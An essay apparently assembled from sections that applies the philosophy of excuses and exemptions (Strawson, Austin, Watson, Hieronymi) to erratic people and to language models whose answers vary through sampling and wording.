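# Excuses and exemptions for agents whose conduct is erratic

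## The difference between excusing a lapse and exempting an agent

Moral philosophers distinguish two ways in which an agent who has done something bad can escape blame. An excuse applies to the act, which was bad but for which the agent is not fully to blame. The agent remains answerable for everything else. An exemption applies to the agent, who is judged not to be a fit target of blame at all, at least for now. The distinction is harder to apply to agents who behave well one day and badly the next for no apparent reason, because each failure looks excusable on its own, while the whole series starts to look like a reason to stop expecting anything of the agent. Some people are erratic in this way, and so are language models, whose answers to the same request can vary.

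Suppose a colleague promises to bring the only key to a hall by nine in the morning but does not come, leaving forty people waiting outside. In one version, the railway cancelled the colleague's train. In another, the colleague is having a manic episode and is certain that the meeting has moved to Lisbon. In a third, the person who sincerely promised to bring the key is the caretaker's four-year-old daughter.

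The forty people will be annoyed whichever version is true, but whether they should also resent the missing person is a separate question. The philosopher P. F. Strawson built an account of responsibility around that question in *Freedom and Resentment* (1962). He used the term "reactive attitudes" for responses such as resentment, gratitude and indignation to the good will, ill will or indifference that a person's conduct shows, which is usually called the person's quality of will. Mere annoyance is different, and *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals* (2020), by the philosopher Pamela Hieronymi, counts frustration, relief and disappointment as objective attitudes. This makes sense, since the weather can disappoint people, but only a confused person resents it. People other than the injured party can also have reactive attitudes. A passer-by may feel indignant on behalf of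 the people in the rain, and the colleague may feel guilty.

The cancelled train is an excuse. Once the forty hear about it, they have no reason to think the colleague did not care about them, and so no reason for resentment. Nothing else changes. They still expect an apology and probably a phone call, they will accept the colleague's next promise, and they will resent it if the colleague breaks that one out of laziness. A colleague who chose the last train that could arrive in time has only a partial excuse and is partly to blame.

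An excuse differs from a justification, which accepts responsibility for an act but denies that it was wrong. If the colleague had missed the meeting to drive an injured cyclist to hospital, the justification would be that missing it was the right thing to do. This distinction goes back to J. L. Austin, and it has its critics. In *Being Fully Excused for Wrongdoing*, Bruno (2022) sets out what he calls the Standard View, on which a full excuse requires that the act was wrong and that the agent is not at all culpable for it. He then argues that the stock examples (ignorance, threats, overpowering urges) can bear directly on what a person ought to do, which leaves no wrong to excuse. Someone who agreed with him might say that the stranded colleague did nothing wrong. This makes little difference to the contrast with exemption, because one would still trust the colleague with the key next week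 whether the absence was justified or excused.

When people say the manic colleague "wasn't himself", they mean that nobody could sensibly hold him to a promise during those few days, not that his failure turned out to be innocent, as it did with the train. He is exempted temporarily, for the length of an abnormal episode. During it, his friends take what Strawson called the objective attitude. They see him as something to be "managed or handled or cured or trained", and they ring his doctor instead of arguing with him about Lisbon. When the episode ends, he is again a person to thank, rely on and quarrel with.

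The four-year-old has a standing exemption. She caused the trouble, since the key was in her pocket, but causing an outcome is different from being morally responsible for it, a distinction that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* entry illustrates with young children. Agents are exempt when others cannot reasonably demand better behaviour from them. (The same entry credits the paired terms "excuse" and "exemption" to the philosopher Gary Watson, writing in 1987.) If anyone deserves resentment here, it is the adult who gave her the key. The child's exemption is standing because it rests on what she is like in general rather than on a temporary condition, though it will lapse as she grows up.

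Exemption differs from even a generous excuse because it takes away gratitude along with resentment, as well as the agent's standing as someone whose word counts. Most adults would much rather hear "it wasn't your fault" than "we shouldn't have relied on you".

*Excuses and exemptions* (del Corral 2015) draws the boundary differently. It treats holding someone responsible as two steps, first explaining an outcome by reference to the agent and then judging the agent morally for it. A plea that disputes the explanation is an exemption, and one that disputes the judgement is an excuse. On that account the cancelled train would arguably count as an exemption, since the railway explains the missed meeting better than the colleague does. The more common usage, which follows Watson, depends on what the plea implies about the agent from then on, and that is the more useful test when the concern is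 conduct over time. But del Corral gives an example that is difficult for any scheme, and erratic agents produce many cases like it. Ann promises to water Bob's plants, the promise never comes to mind, and the plants die. Ann did not choose to forget, yet people expect each other to take steps to remember their promises, and they hold her responsible for not having done so. Her lapse was a single failure to do what she was bound to do, with no cancelled train or illness to explain it.

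### What a language model is and why its answers vary

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next token, a word or part of a word, is to follow. Developers first train it on billions or trillions of examples, adjusting the numbers inside it as they go, and then train it further by rewarding the outputs they want and penalising the ones they do not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives this outline and also covers AI agents, which are language models that developers have connected to tools such as a web browser or a memory so that they can carry out tasks as well as write.

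According to a guide from the University of New Mexico, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, the software around it draws one according to those probabilities, and the process repeats. Each token drawn becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next. Suppose a customer asks whether a shop will take back a coat after forty days, and "No" has a 90% chance of coming first and "Yes" a 10% chance. About one time in ten, the answer will open with "Yes" and probably go on to give reasons for saying yes, even though the question, the policy and the model are the same. Such differences between outputs when someone runs the same input again are called sampling variance.

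Users of many models can reduce the randomness with a setting called temperature, which controls how far the draw strays from the most likely token. At zero, the software is meant to pick the most likely token every time. Yet Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, warns developers that identical inputs may give different outputs even at temperature zero. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists as causes the way computers round numbers, the scheduling of calculations on the chips, and how many other requests the server is handling at that moment. Adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit of the result, and when two tokens are nearly tied, that digit can change which one is picked. Some newer models don't give users this control. According to the programming site Real Python, Anthropic's models released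 after Claude Opus 4.6 reject any temperature other than 1.0.

The other source of variation is the text itself. A model computes its probabilities from its context, which consists of the operator's standing instructions, the earlier conversation, any documents, and the exact wording of the request. A change to any of these can shift the probabilities. Context sensitivity, meaning differences in conduct that come from changes in wording, setting or earlier conversation, is mostly a good thing. A question about drug doses should get different answers in a hospital's system and a homework helper. But changes that shouldn't matter can also shift the probabilities. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of one customer who writes "end my plan" and another who writes "cancel my subscription". When they reworded tasks for 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, some models handled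 the rewording far better than others, and many that dealt well with a broken tool still had trouble with paraphrases.

Another difference is that the colleague with the key remembers the rain and the forty people. A model starts each run from the same internal numbers, and nothing from an earlier run, including a failure, carries over unless somebody puts it into the text.

### Three kinds of erratic conduct

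"Erratic" covers several patterns of failure, and people often don't say which they mean. For example, three clerks, Anna, Bert and Clara, each decide a hundred refund requests under the same written policy. Anna gets ninety-five right. If she sees the other five again on another day, she will very likely get them right, though she may slip on one she handled correctly before. Bert also gets ninety-five right, but he fails on the five requests that mention a lawyer, and he will do so every time he sees them. Clara sometimes follows the policy and sometimes ignores it, and a manager who has read her whole file still cannot predict what she will do with the next request.

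Anna lapses rarely and at random. Bert fails consistently in certain settings. Clara's conduct has no discernible pattern. One complaint that Rabanser and colleagues make about the usual tests of AI agents is that accuracy alone does not distinguish an agent that fails predictably on particular tasks, like Bert, from one that fails at random at the same rate, like Anna. A tester has to repeat the same letters to detect Anna's pattern and vary them to detect Bert's.

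*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measures part of this contrast. It reports tests in which a fixed model usually answered each question at least thirty times, and it splits the model's error into bias, the tendency to go wrong in the same way each time, and variance, the tendency to go wrong differently. Error-incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, from 0 when all the error is consistent to 1 when all of it is inconsistent. Anna would score close to 1 and Bert close to 0. Because the score doesn't measure how much error there is, a model that almost never fails can still score close to 1, so a high score doesn't show that a model's conduct is generally chaotic. Some of the paper's results do look more like Clara, however. When asked a question about being disconnected, Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different response in nearly every sample.

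Whether an agent's lapses have "no discernible pattern" depends partly on the agent and partly on what the observer knows. If somebody eventually notices that Clara ignores the policy only after a long telephone call, she was like Bert all along. The observer's knowledge matters more for language models than for people, because an engineer with access to the model can look for the trigger, while a customer sees one odd reply. The kinds can also mix, since a model may fail at random in every setting but much more often in one.

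### Two questions and the evidence for them

It is not always clear which plea fits which kind of conduct. A rare slip of Anna's seems to call for an ordinary excuse, but an excuse normally gives a reason for the lapse, such as a late train, a threat or a mistake about the date, and "it came out that way this time" gives none. Bert may need a plea that covers one setting and leaves him answerable in all the others, and it is not obvious that either excuse or exemption, as defined so far, allows for that. With Clara, people may wonder whether there is anyone to make a plea for.

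The other question is how much inconsistency turns an excuse into an exemption. Repetition can increase blame or lead people to set it aside. One cancelled train excuses the colleague, but after the tenth on the same line, people say the colleague should have caught an earlier one, and they blame more than they did at the start. After a tenth manic episode, they are more likely to have someone else hold the key, and they hardly blame the colleague. The number of failures alone therefore doesn't settle how to judge the agent. Russell, in *Free Will and Moral Sentiments*, objects that Strawson conflated being abnormal with being incapable, and the difference is hard to ignore when an agent is erratic. Such an agent is plainly unusual, but the people in the rain would need to know whether it was able to do better.

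The evidence on these questions comes from three very different sources. Everyday excuses show where speakers already draw lines, though they drew them with people in mind. Theories of responsibility give reasons for the lines and name the powers an agent needs to be responsible. R. Jay Wallace names reflective self-control, the power to grasp moral reasons and to govern conduct by them. Others name reasons-responsiveness, or how far the agent's conduct would change if the reasons changed. Judges and psychiatrists deal with people whose powers come and go, and must decide each case whether or not theory has settled the question.

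Some philosophers argue that it is a mistake to ask whether a machine should be excused or exempted, because something that runs on chance or has no will needs neither. If any of these arguments succeeds, the differences between Anna, Bert and Clara will not matter for models. Experimenters, unlike courts, can run the same moment a hundred times, or change one word and keep everything else the same. They can measure how often a model fails and what triggers the failures, but a failure rate does not by itself establish blame. Real incidents also provide evidence of how people react when they have lost money or data and want to know whether to hold the model, the company that made it or the person who switched it on to account, though those people can be wrong about who is responsible.

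## What everyday excuses show about lapses

People excuse random slips even when nobody can give a reason for them. J. L. Austin, an Oxford philosopher, studied how people make excuses in his 1956 lecture "A Plea for Excuses", reprinted in *Philosophical Papers* (Austin, 1961). He explains that the words people use to excuse themselves have survived generations of practical use, so they probably mark more distinctions than a philosopher could invent in an afternoon. Excuses also show parts of acting that nobody notices until an action goes wrong.

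Someone who drops a tea tray to head off a quarrel has a justification, and someone who drops it because of a wasp has an excuse. Some pleas could be either. "He provoked me" may be an excuse, meaning that I lost my temper, or a justification, meaning that he deserved it. Austin also notes that someone else can make the plea on the agent's behalf, which matters if the agent is a machine.

Austin thinks that "few excuses get us out of it completely", and that the average one only reduces our blame. Somebody who has broken a friend's dish may have no better excuse than clumsiness, which is itself a fault. If each excuse leaves a little blame behind, the blame adds up for agents who lapse often. A guest who keeps breaking dishes can have a lot to answer for even though every excuse was honest.

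### Donkeys, snails and babies

In Austin's best-known example, two neighbours keep their donkeys in the same field. One takes a dislike to his donkey and shoots the animal he thinks is his, then finds it was the other man's. In another version he aims at the right donkey, but the animals move as he fires and he hits the wrong one. Austin asks what the man should say on his neighbour's doorstep. Most philosophers have answered that he shot the donkey by mistake in the first version and by accident in the second. The histories of the words support this answer, since "accident" originally meant something that befalls a person and "mistake" meant taking the wrong thing.

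In *Linguistic experiments and ordinary language philosophy*, Hansen and Chemla (2015) gave English speakers online one version each of Austin's donkey stories. For the misidentified donkey, 96 people chose "by mistake" and 22 chose "by accident". When the animals moved, 65 chose "by mistake" and 58 chose "by accident", which is too close to show a preference. Answers differed reliably between the two stories, so Austin was right that the phrases differ, though "by mistake" covers more than he seems to have thought.

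Austin's sense of ordinary usage was less reliable in another essay, where he describes a man who drives over a child's go-cart on his way to quell a riot. Austin insists that the man did so deliberately but not intentionally. Readers who saw Austin's commentary agreed with him by 50 to 8, but without it, readers split 27 to 32. An argument about erratic agents can probably rely on the difference between accident and mistake, but it shouldn't depend on Austin's finest distinctions.

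Austin's example of inadvertence is a walker who crushes a snail on a public path. Crushing the snail was a side effect of walking, and the walker did not watch his feet closely enough to prevent it. People accept this plea for a snail but not for a baby, because "you ought to look where you are putting your great feet". The walker's description of what happened may be just as true in both cases, but people demand more care when more is at stake.

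How far a lapse can be excused also depends on the kind of task. Austin observes that a misspelling may be a slip but is hardly an accident, because spelling follows rules and people expect each other to get it right. By the same standard, a clerk who miscopies an account number has less excuse than one who misjudges the tone of a letter.

### Where an action goes wrong

Austin thought that different excuses point to different stages of acting. An agent must have information about the situation, appreciate what it amounts to, make a plan, and carry it out. Inattention and clumsiness are faults in carrying out the plan. He thought people most often overlook the stage of appreciation, when the agent puts the facts into a form to which they can apply their principles. He compares failure at this stage to that of a schoolchild who knows how to solve quadratic equations and has all the facts about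 the pipes and cisterns, yet arrives at the answer "3½ men".

J. L. Austin's "A Plea for Excuses" discusses the trial of an asylum attendant named Finney at Shrewsbury in 1874. Finney had bathed a patient, Thomas Watkins, let the water out and asked him to get out. A new attendant then distracted Finney with a question. Watkins was still in the bath when Finney reached down to run clean water, turned the hot tap by mistake and scalded him to death. The judge told the jury that Finney was not liable if they found "inadvertence not amounting to culpability", which he said was properly called an accident. The jury acquitted Finney.

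Austin complains that the judge mixed several pleas together and never said which act he was excusing. Finney was more precise, saying that he "made a mistake in the tap". Knocking the hot tap while reaching for the cold one would have been inadvertence. Finney's mistake resulted in Watkins being scalded, but saying that he scalded Watkins by mistake would wrongly suggest that he had meant to scald someone else.

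Finney also made two mistakes, thinking the bath was empty and turning on the wrong tap. The judge said that turning on the hot water instead of the cold would have been gross negligence if Finney had known Watkins was there. So whether the mistake with the tap was trivial or criminal depended on the earlier mistake about the bath.

Finney could explain his slip by the distraction, but some slips have no explanation. In a footnote, Austin imagines a soldier who hears "Right turn" and turns left. The soldier was listening and can tell left from right, though the sergeant will suggest otherwise. Austin calls this "a simple, pure mistake" and says it often happens. Ordinary speech therefore does have a plea for Anna, the clerk who gets a few refund requests wrong at random.

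Amaya's *Agency and Mistakes* gives similar everyday cases. You decide to have a milkshake at lunch but, while thinking about a paper you are writing, you walk out of habit to the salad bar. Your desires, beliefs and plans were in order, but you failed to act on them. Amaya argues that such performance mistakes are common among capable agents, and that philosophers have wrongly treated them as oddities. Their being common makes them easier to forgive, but the excuse is still weak, because the listener has to accept that there was no malice and no incapacity, mainly on the basis of the soldier's record of turning the right way.

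### What repetition does to a plea

Suppose the man with the gun returns to his neighbour's doorstep a month later with another dead donkey, and again a month after that. Each time he aimed carefully at his own donkey, but the animals moved. By the third visit, his neighbour will say that he should have known they move and led his own donkey out of the field first.

"By accident" works as a plea only while the event is one the agent could not be expected to guard against, and earlier accidents are warnings. Friggieri, in *J.L. Austin on Excuses*, makes the underlying point with a man who digs a trench across a road to water his geraniums. When someone has an accident because of the trench, it is useless for him to protest that he never intended it or never imagined it, because he should have foreseen it. The third shot may have been as unlucky as the first. What the neighbour now blames,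 though, is the decision to go on shooting into a shared field, and that decision was no accident. (Courts have their own ways of dealing with repeated lapses.)

Repetition also weakens a plea by changing what people believe about the agent. Baron (2007), in *Excuses, Excuses*, argues that people offer excuses for more reasons than Austin mentions, and connects excuses to the "rules of civility". Duff, commenting on Baron's paper in *Excuses, Moral and Legal*, says one of these further reasons is to stop someone inferring a person's character or feelings from what the person did. If I tell a waiting friend "The bus was late", I am trying to stop her concluding that I don't value our lunches. The excuse may be true every week, but by the tenth week she will have drawn that conclusion anyway.

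An excuse offered purely out of politeness can remain acceptable much longer, since nobody relies on it. Baron's example is a parent who arrives late at a meeting after talking to a child's teacher and says "I couldn't get away," although the delay was justified. Duff doubts that this is an excuse and considers it a politely worded justification.

A plea of mistake fails in another way. If the soldier turns left on every third order, the sergeant's suggestion that he can't tell left from right starts to look correct. In a discussion of belief, Kearl (2022), in *Good Thinking*, distinguishes performance errors, which come from failing to use a competence one has, from competence errors, which come from not having enough of it. Kearl argues that people who lack the competence are exempt from assessment, so their beliefs are not even excusably unjustified. If the same holds for action, a long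 enough run of "mistakes" is evidence that they weren't performance errors. The run has to be long relative to the number of attempts, since a soldier who has turned the wrong way ten times in twenty years of drill can obviously tell left from right.

Frankfurt (2008) holds in *Inadvertence and Moral Responsibility* that people are not morally responsible for what they bring about inadvertently, and that repetition need not add any moral blame. In his view, a fireman who drops a man from a twelfth-storey window because his hands are slippery from earlier rescues deserves as much moral praise as an equally brave colleague who succeeds. Frankfurt still expects the fireman to be embarrassed, perhaps deeply, because the outcome showed a limit to what he can do. If it happens repeatedly, the fireman may be ashamed of being "generally unreliable in situations of a certain kind".

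Frankfurt's extreme case is the blameless carrier of a dreadful disease. Punishing the carrier would be grotesque, but others may protect themselves even if doing so places a considerable burden on the carrier. On this view, repeated lapses change what people may do about an agent without changing the agent's guilt.

The neighbour and Frankfurt seem to disagree, but much depends on whether the agent could have avoided the situation. Frankfurt also discusses two equally reckless drivers, only one of whom kills a pedestrian, and he blames both equally for endangering lives. A fireman who knew that his grip kept failing and hid it to stay on ladder duty would be much more like those drivers than like the disease carrier. So Frankfurt can blame the fireman for staying on duty, even if he doesn't blame him for each fall.

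Unlike the other pleas, clumsiness becomes more credible with repetition. Gardner's *The Gist of Excuses* distinguishes acting dishonestly on one occasion from being dishonest, which is a tendency. In the same way, someone can knock over a glass clumsily without being a clumsy person. But somebody who pleads clumsiness every week is describing a tendency of his, and his friends will stop handing him the tray. They have begun to exempt him, though only from carrying things, and they still expect him to keep his promises.

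"Careless" also describes a tendency, as "clumsy" does, but people blame a careless man more with each glass he breaks. The reason seems to be that they attribute a careless man's failures to how much trouble he takes, and a clumsy man's to what he is able to do. This helps to explain why repetition sometimes increases blame and sometimes leads people to set it aside. After enough lapses, people describe the agent rather than the acts, and whether they still blame him depends on which description they settle on.

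Adverbs of excuse are not much use for Clara, the clerk whose decisions follow no pattern. Austin holds that such an adverb is appropriate only when an act departs from the normal way of doing it. He meant what is normal for an action, such as sitting down or yawning, but the point extends naturally to what is normal for an agent. If Clara ignores the policy about as often as she follows it, she has no usual conduct that her manager could compare a decision with in order to call it a mistake.

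### Fitting the words to a language model

In a version of the earlier example, a customer wants to return a coat after forty days, but the shop's limit is thirty. The model assigns "No" nine times the probability of "Yes", but the software randomly selects "Yes". The model had the information it needed, because the policy was in its context. In a loose sense it had also appreciated the situation, because its probabilities favoured the right answer. The failure came at execution, when the software selected the answer.

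"By accident" fits the draw quite well, because something happened to the reply after the model had, so to speak, taken aim. "By mistake" fits the reply itself, because the wrong one of two answers came out, as with the soldier. "Inadvertently" doesn't fit, because answering the customer was the main task, not a side effect. "Clumsy" would fit only a model that often made this kind of error.

But the 10% is the model's own figure, and a better model might have given "Yes" one chance in ten thousand. The draw is therefore more like an unsteady hand than an animal moving at the wrong moment. A slip in the first word also becomes bad information for all the later ones, so the rest of the reply may describe a generous returns policy that doesn't exist. Finney's hand, by contrast, slipped once, at the end. Austin warns against looking for a single label in such cases, because if a mistake results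 in an accident, there is no use in asking which of the two "it" was.

Suppose a customer writes "end my plan" and the model replies with the date on which the plan ends. The model had all the information it needed and its reply is accurate, but it failed in appreciation, as the schoolchild did with the cisterns. It clearly did this "by mistake" and not "by accident", because it took one request for another, as the man took one donkey for another. If the model misreads the phrase nearly every time, it is like Bert, the clerk who always fails on letters that mention a lawyer, and "misconception" would be a better word than "mistake".

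Failures can also occur at other stages. If the shop never gave the model its returns policy, the fault is in the information, and the shop is mostly to blame. A model that understands the request but closes the account before paying out the balance has planned badly. One that plans correctly but types the wrong account number has failed in execution, and Austin's remark about spelling implies that a mistake in this kind of task is hard to excuse.

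A customer who sees one wrong reply usually can't tell whether it came from a bad draw or a misreading. In Finney's case, the court had his statement about what he had thought and done. A model will also explain its error if asked, but the explanation is new text and may not describe what caused the error. Running the request again is a better test, because a misreading tends to recur and a bad draw usually doesn't.

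Repetition also works differently for a model that carries nothing over from one run to the next, because earlier accidents can't warn it as they warned the man with the gun. They can still warn the shop that uses it. If the shop's manager knows that one reply in ten includes a promise of a refund the shop won't pay, and leaves the system running, the manager is like the man who dug the trench. Each reply may still be an accident, but that is no longer much of an excuse for the shop.

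### The limits of ordinary usage

All this shows that Austin's words can be used to sort a model's failures, but not that a model can have an excuse. Austin said that ordinary language is not the last word, because it reflects the practical business of life and developed without the help of microscopes and later scientific instruments. Psychologists can describe compulsive washing, for example, but he notes that everyday speech has no settled adverb for it because it had seldom mattered enough in practice. Similarly, until recently nobody needed a word for an answer that software had drawn at random from a list of likely ones.

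Austin also warned that words carry old pictures with them. He supposed that people formed the idea of causing from their own simple actions, such as shoving a stone, and at first took every event to be the act of a man or a spirit. He thought that a word stretched too far from its original case becomes a source of "confusion and superstition". The phrase "by mistake" carries a picture of somebody who reaches for one thing and takes another. Perhaps a model has something close enough to an intention for that picture to fit, but English speakers' willingness to use the phrase about a model is not evidence that it does.

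Duff points out that people who offer an excuse present themselves as responsible agents who can act for reasons and answer for what they did. R. Jay Wallace, who sorted excuses into types, also had human agents in mind. An engineer can say that a model cancelled the wrong account "by mistake" simply to record which part of the process failed, but anyone who offers those words as an excuse for the model assumes that it was answerable for what it did.

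## Strawson's two groups of pleas

In section 4 of "Freedom and Resentment", a lecture he gave to the British Academy in May 1962, Strawson sorted the things people say to soften resentment into two groups. Pleas in the first group, such as "He didn't mean to", excuse what someone did while still treating him as a responsible agent. "He's only a child" belongs to the second group, because it implies that holding him responsible at all was a mistake. Strawson's subject was determinism, the thesis that earlier causes fix everything that happens, including everything people do. Some philosophers held that if determinism is true, nobody deserves blame. Strawson proposed to look first at the reasons people actually have for giving up resentment, and then to ask whether determinism would supply any of them.

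### What the pleas ask people to suspend

If someone treads on your hand, it may hurt just as much whether he did it accidentally while trying to help you or out of contempt, but you will resent the contempt in a way that you won't resent the accident. The pleas in Strawson's first group show that an injury was more like the accident. They include "He didn't mean to", "He hadn't realized" and "He didn't know", and also "He couldn't help it" when the speaker can add something like "He was pushed" or "They left him no alternative". The group is wider than "excuse" in the strict sense, because it also includes "It was the only way", which Austin would probably have called a justification.

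Anyone who makes one of these pleas asks the injured person to stop resenting this injury but to keep every other attitude to the agent as it was. Strawson thinks people demand a certain degree of goodwill from each other, and a plea of this kind shows that the agent met the demand even though somebody got hurt. In a footnote he allows that the agent's attitude may not have been exactly what we demand, as long as it wasn't one we demand that people not have. Someone who was a little careless can therefore still be excused. Making and accepting such pleas is an ordinary part of living with others, "since things go wrong and situations are complicated".

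Pleas in the second group go much further than those in the first, because they are offered as reasons to suspend all reactive attitudes to the agent, either at the time of the act or permanently. Strawson divides them into two subgroups. The first covers normal agents in abnormal circumstances. Perhaps the agent "wasn't himself", had recently been under severe strain, or was carrying out a post-hypnotic suggestion. The second covers agents who are ill or immature, even if their circumstances are normal. Strawson's examples are "He's only a child", "He's a hopeless schizophrenic" (the language is dated) and "That's purely compulsive behaviour on his part".

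Someone who takes the objective attitude toward another person can still feel fear, pity or even some kinds of love, but not resentment, gratitude or forgiveness. He can fight the other person and perhaps negotiate with him, but can only pretend to quarrel or reason with him. He also stops seeing the other person as someone with moral obligations in the ordinary way. The man who was pushed met the demand for goodwill, whereas nobody seriously made that demand of the small child.

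The labels "excuse" and "exemption" are Watson's, not Strawson's. Watson explained exemption by asking whether it makes sense to address a moral demand to the agent. Hieronymi (2024), in *Strawson's Ethical Naturalism*, now thinks that "exemption" is a misleading and sometimes dangerous word. She prefers to say that the quality of the person's will ceases to "matter", meaning only that other people stop reacting to it with resentment or gratitude. Her wording suits erratic agents rather well, because a person's will can cease to matter for an afternoon, or across one range of behaviour. Russell, by contrast, describes an exempt agent as an inappropriate target of these attitudes "more generally", not only in the case at hand. The plea "He wasn't himself" fits that description awkwardly, since it covers more than one act but much less than the agent's whole life.

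### An agent who is often not himself

Strawson calls the first subgroup "far less important" than the second and dismisses it in a few lines. But an erratic agent belongs primarily in that subgroup, because he behaves well much of the time and his friends will naturally say that he was not himself on his bad days.

Strawson says that the plea "He wasn't himself" deserves to be taken seriously even though it is "logically comic", as a man can hardly be anybody else. He gives two reasons why it weakens or removes resentment. The first is about who acted. We do not resent the man he is for what "the man he is not" did, or at least we resent him less. The second is about what other people usually have to put up with. Because "we normally have to deal with him under normal stresses", we don't feel about his conduct under abnormal stresses as we would if he had acted that way on an ordinary day.

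When the episodes are frequent, one of the two reasons can hold without the other. If the colleague with the key has one manic episode in ten years, both hold. If he has three a year and each lasts a fortnight, he is still himself for about forty-six weeks out of fifty-two, and his friends can tell which weeks those are. But the people who rely on him have to treat the episodes as a normal part of knowing him, and they will want a second key. If the episodes take up half the year, it is hard to say why only the other half should count as the man himself.

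Other things matter besides how often the episodes come. Glover, in *Psychiatric Disorder and the Reactive Attitudes*, discusses an easygoing man who becomes stubborn and bad-tempered as his dementia progresses. His family may say "it is not him but his illness" every day for years, because they knew him for decades before it began. Schizophrenia is harder, since it often starts in youth and some people then swing between crisis and withdrawal for the rest of their lives. Glover imagines a treatment that restores the earlier personality. Everyone would then say that the hostility had been the illness, but it seems odd that how we should view the hostility now would depend on whether scientists later find that treatment. Yet if no cure comes, attributing the hostility to the illness means saying that the real self of a man of forty is a teenage boy whom nobody is likely to see again. Glover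 thinks any answer is at least as much a decision as a discovery.

The plea does not work for people with personality disorders, because these disorders emerge so early that no other personality had time to form. Glover concludes that the hostility of someone with such a disorder is that person's real attitude. The plea therefore requires a self that people can identify independently of the bad episodes. That self is usually in the past, but it can also be in the future. To explain Strawson, Bennett (2008), in *Accountability (II)*, gives the example of a man who commits a murder because of a brain tumour and will be mild and law-abiding once surgeons have removed it.

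Of the three clerks, Anna has the clearest normal self, since she is nearly always right. But "she wasn't herself" is a strange plea for her few mistakes, because she was under no strain and nothing about her had changed when she made them. A plea from Strawson's first group is needed instead. "He wasn't himself" fits Bert better, because he fails when a letter mentions a lawyer. His manager can regard such letters as abnormal stresses if Bert sees two a year, but if he works in the complaints department and sees them daily, they are normal stresses of his job. For Clara the plea fails, as "by mistake" did, because she has no usual conduct.

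A language model that wrongly tells one customer in ten that the shop will take back a late coat is like Anna in this respect. The same unchanged parameters produce both the right answer and the wrong one, so the occasional error is part of the model's normal behavior rather than an episode in which it was not itself. The plea is more plausible when something unusual in the text has changed the model's conduct, such as an instruction hidden in a document that a customer uploads, which is somewhat like Strawson's example of post-hypnotic suggestion. Even then, only someone who knows how the model usually behaves can make the plea, and a customer who has seen a single reply does not know this.

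### Attitudes that are only half suspended

Strawson admitted that his contrast between the two kinds of attitude was crude, and at the end of section 5 he gives two cases that fall between them. In one, parents cannot take either attitude purely towards a young child, because the child is "potentially and increasingly capable" of resentment, gratitude and similar attitudes, and of being a proper object of them, but isn't yet truly capable of either. So they scold a four-year-old for breaking a promise partly because she has done wrong and partly to teach her what a promise is. Strawson compares such exchanges to rehearsals that gradually turn into real performances.

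Strawson's other case is the psychoanalyst, who suspends ordinary moral reactions to a patient. The analyst's detachment is qualified by its aim of making detachment unnecessary. As treatment succeeds, the patient's behaviour comes to make sense in terms of conscious purposes instead of only unconscious ones, and the analyst can stop holding back. Bennett instead puts this case among situations in which blame would not be flatly inappropriate but would do so much harm that people should withhold it. He therefore allows that the patient may be perfectly fit for resentment but better off without it, whereas Strawson considers the patient partly unfit for it.

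The cases of the parent and the analyst are both useful for thinking about erratic people, but neither quite fits them. A parent's compromise shifts in one direction as the child grows up, while an erratic adult's friends have to move back and forth between arguing with him and looking after him. The prospect of recovery justifies the analyst's detachment, but some erratic people have no such prospect. Glover recommends continuing to react to the cruelty of people with personality disorders while remembering that causes outside their control largely shaped them. He says he found this difficult when he interviewed patients in a secure hospital, many of whom told him about terrible childhoods.

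People can also arrive at the objective attitude in a less respectable way. Strawson says that we can adopt it towards perfectly normal adults, out of curiosity, as an aid to policy, or as a refuge from "the strains of involvement". He calls this ability a resource, and thinks that people can't keep it up for long. After an erratic friend has broken several arrangements, people may start to treat him as a case simply because they have had enough, though he may be no less able to keep his word than before. Anyone who says "you can't expect anything of him" should therefore be clear about whether they mean that he can't keep his word or that they are tired of dealing with him.

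### Exemption for outliers

Strawson's argument about determinism depends on the second group of pleas. He says that we exempt people because they are in some way abnormal, and that no consistent thesis could imply that "abnormality is the universal condition". Determinism, if true, is true of everyone, so it can't be a reason to exempt everyone.

Hieronymi argues that if "ordinary" relationships are statistically ordinary ones, Strawson's claim that not everyone can be abnormal is a serious argument and not the play on words it can resemble. Suppose a man has a disorder that leaves him unable to control his impulses. A sceptic about blame will say that we exempt him because his brain caused what he did, and that everyone's brain causes what they do. On Hieronymi's reading, we exempt him because he can't manage dealings with others that most people can, at least where those impulses are concerned,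 and it is impossible for most people to be in that position.

To show how this works, she imagines a society in which everyone naturally has the memory, attention and self-control that people now have when they are fairly drunk. From the outside, its members would seem to treat each other much as we treat drunk people. They would let outbursts pass, and they wouldn't count on anybody to remember a request. But they would not be exempting each other. Forgetting a request would not be disrespectful there, because the demands people made on each other would have fallen to what they could do.

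Hieronymi thinks exemptions must be rare for two reasons. First, if everyone were exempt, no demands would be left, and she and Strawson think people could not give up living together by making demands on one another and would have no reason to. Second, a demand that people seldom enforce with resentment stops being a demand. She adds that standards can also differ between groups within one society, such as primary school classrooms, homes for people with impaired memory, and the mafia.

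The mafia illustrates the worry that, if demands adjust to what is usual, cruelty might cease to be wrong because it had become common. Hieronymi replies that people can criticise the usual standards by appeal to ideals, such as equality, and that some of these criticisms can succeed. She distinguishes limits set by nature, such as how much people can remember, from limits a society can change, such as how far its members respect women. A reformer who demands more memory than people have will look unreasonable, and others will soon treat him as a crank. A reformer who demands respect for a subjugated group may also be treated badly, but the demand can be reasonable and can last, because people can meet it and the harm to those who suffer may well outweigh the burden of changing.

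### Which agents to compare with which

If Hieronymi is right, a whole kind of agent can be erratic without being exempt. We would demand less of its members than of steadier agents, but we would still demand something. In the drunk society, a man who forgets your birthday has done nothing wrong, but one who trips you up for fun has, and you will resent it. You might also be grateful to somebody who took the trouble to write your request down. Neither resentment nor gratitude would be appropriate towards a fully exempt agent, whatever it did.

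So it matters which agents count as the same kind. Suppose that a shop's model gets one refund request in ten wrong, that experienced human clerks get one in a hundred wrong, and that most other models do about as badly. The model is an outlier compared with the clerks, so Hieronymi's reasoning points towards exempting it. But if we compare it with other models, it is ordinary, and the same reasoning points towards lower demands.

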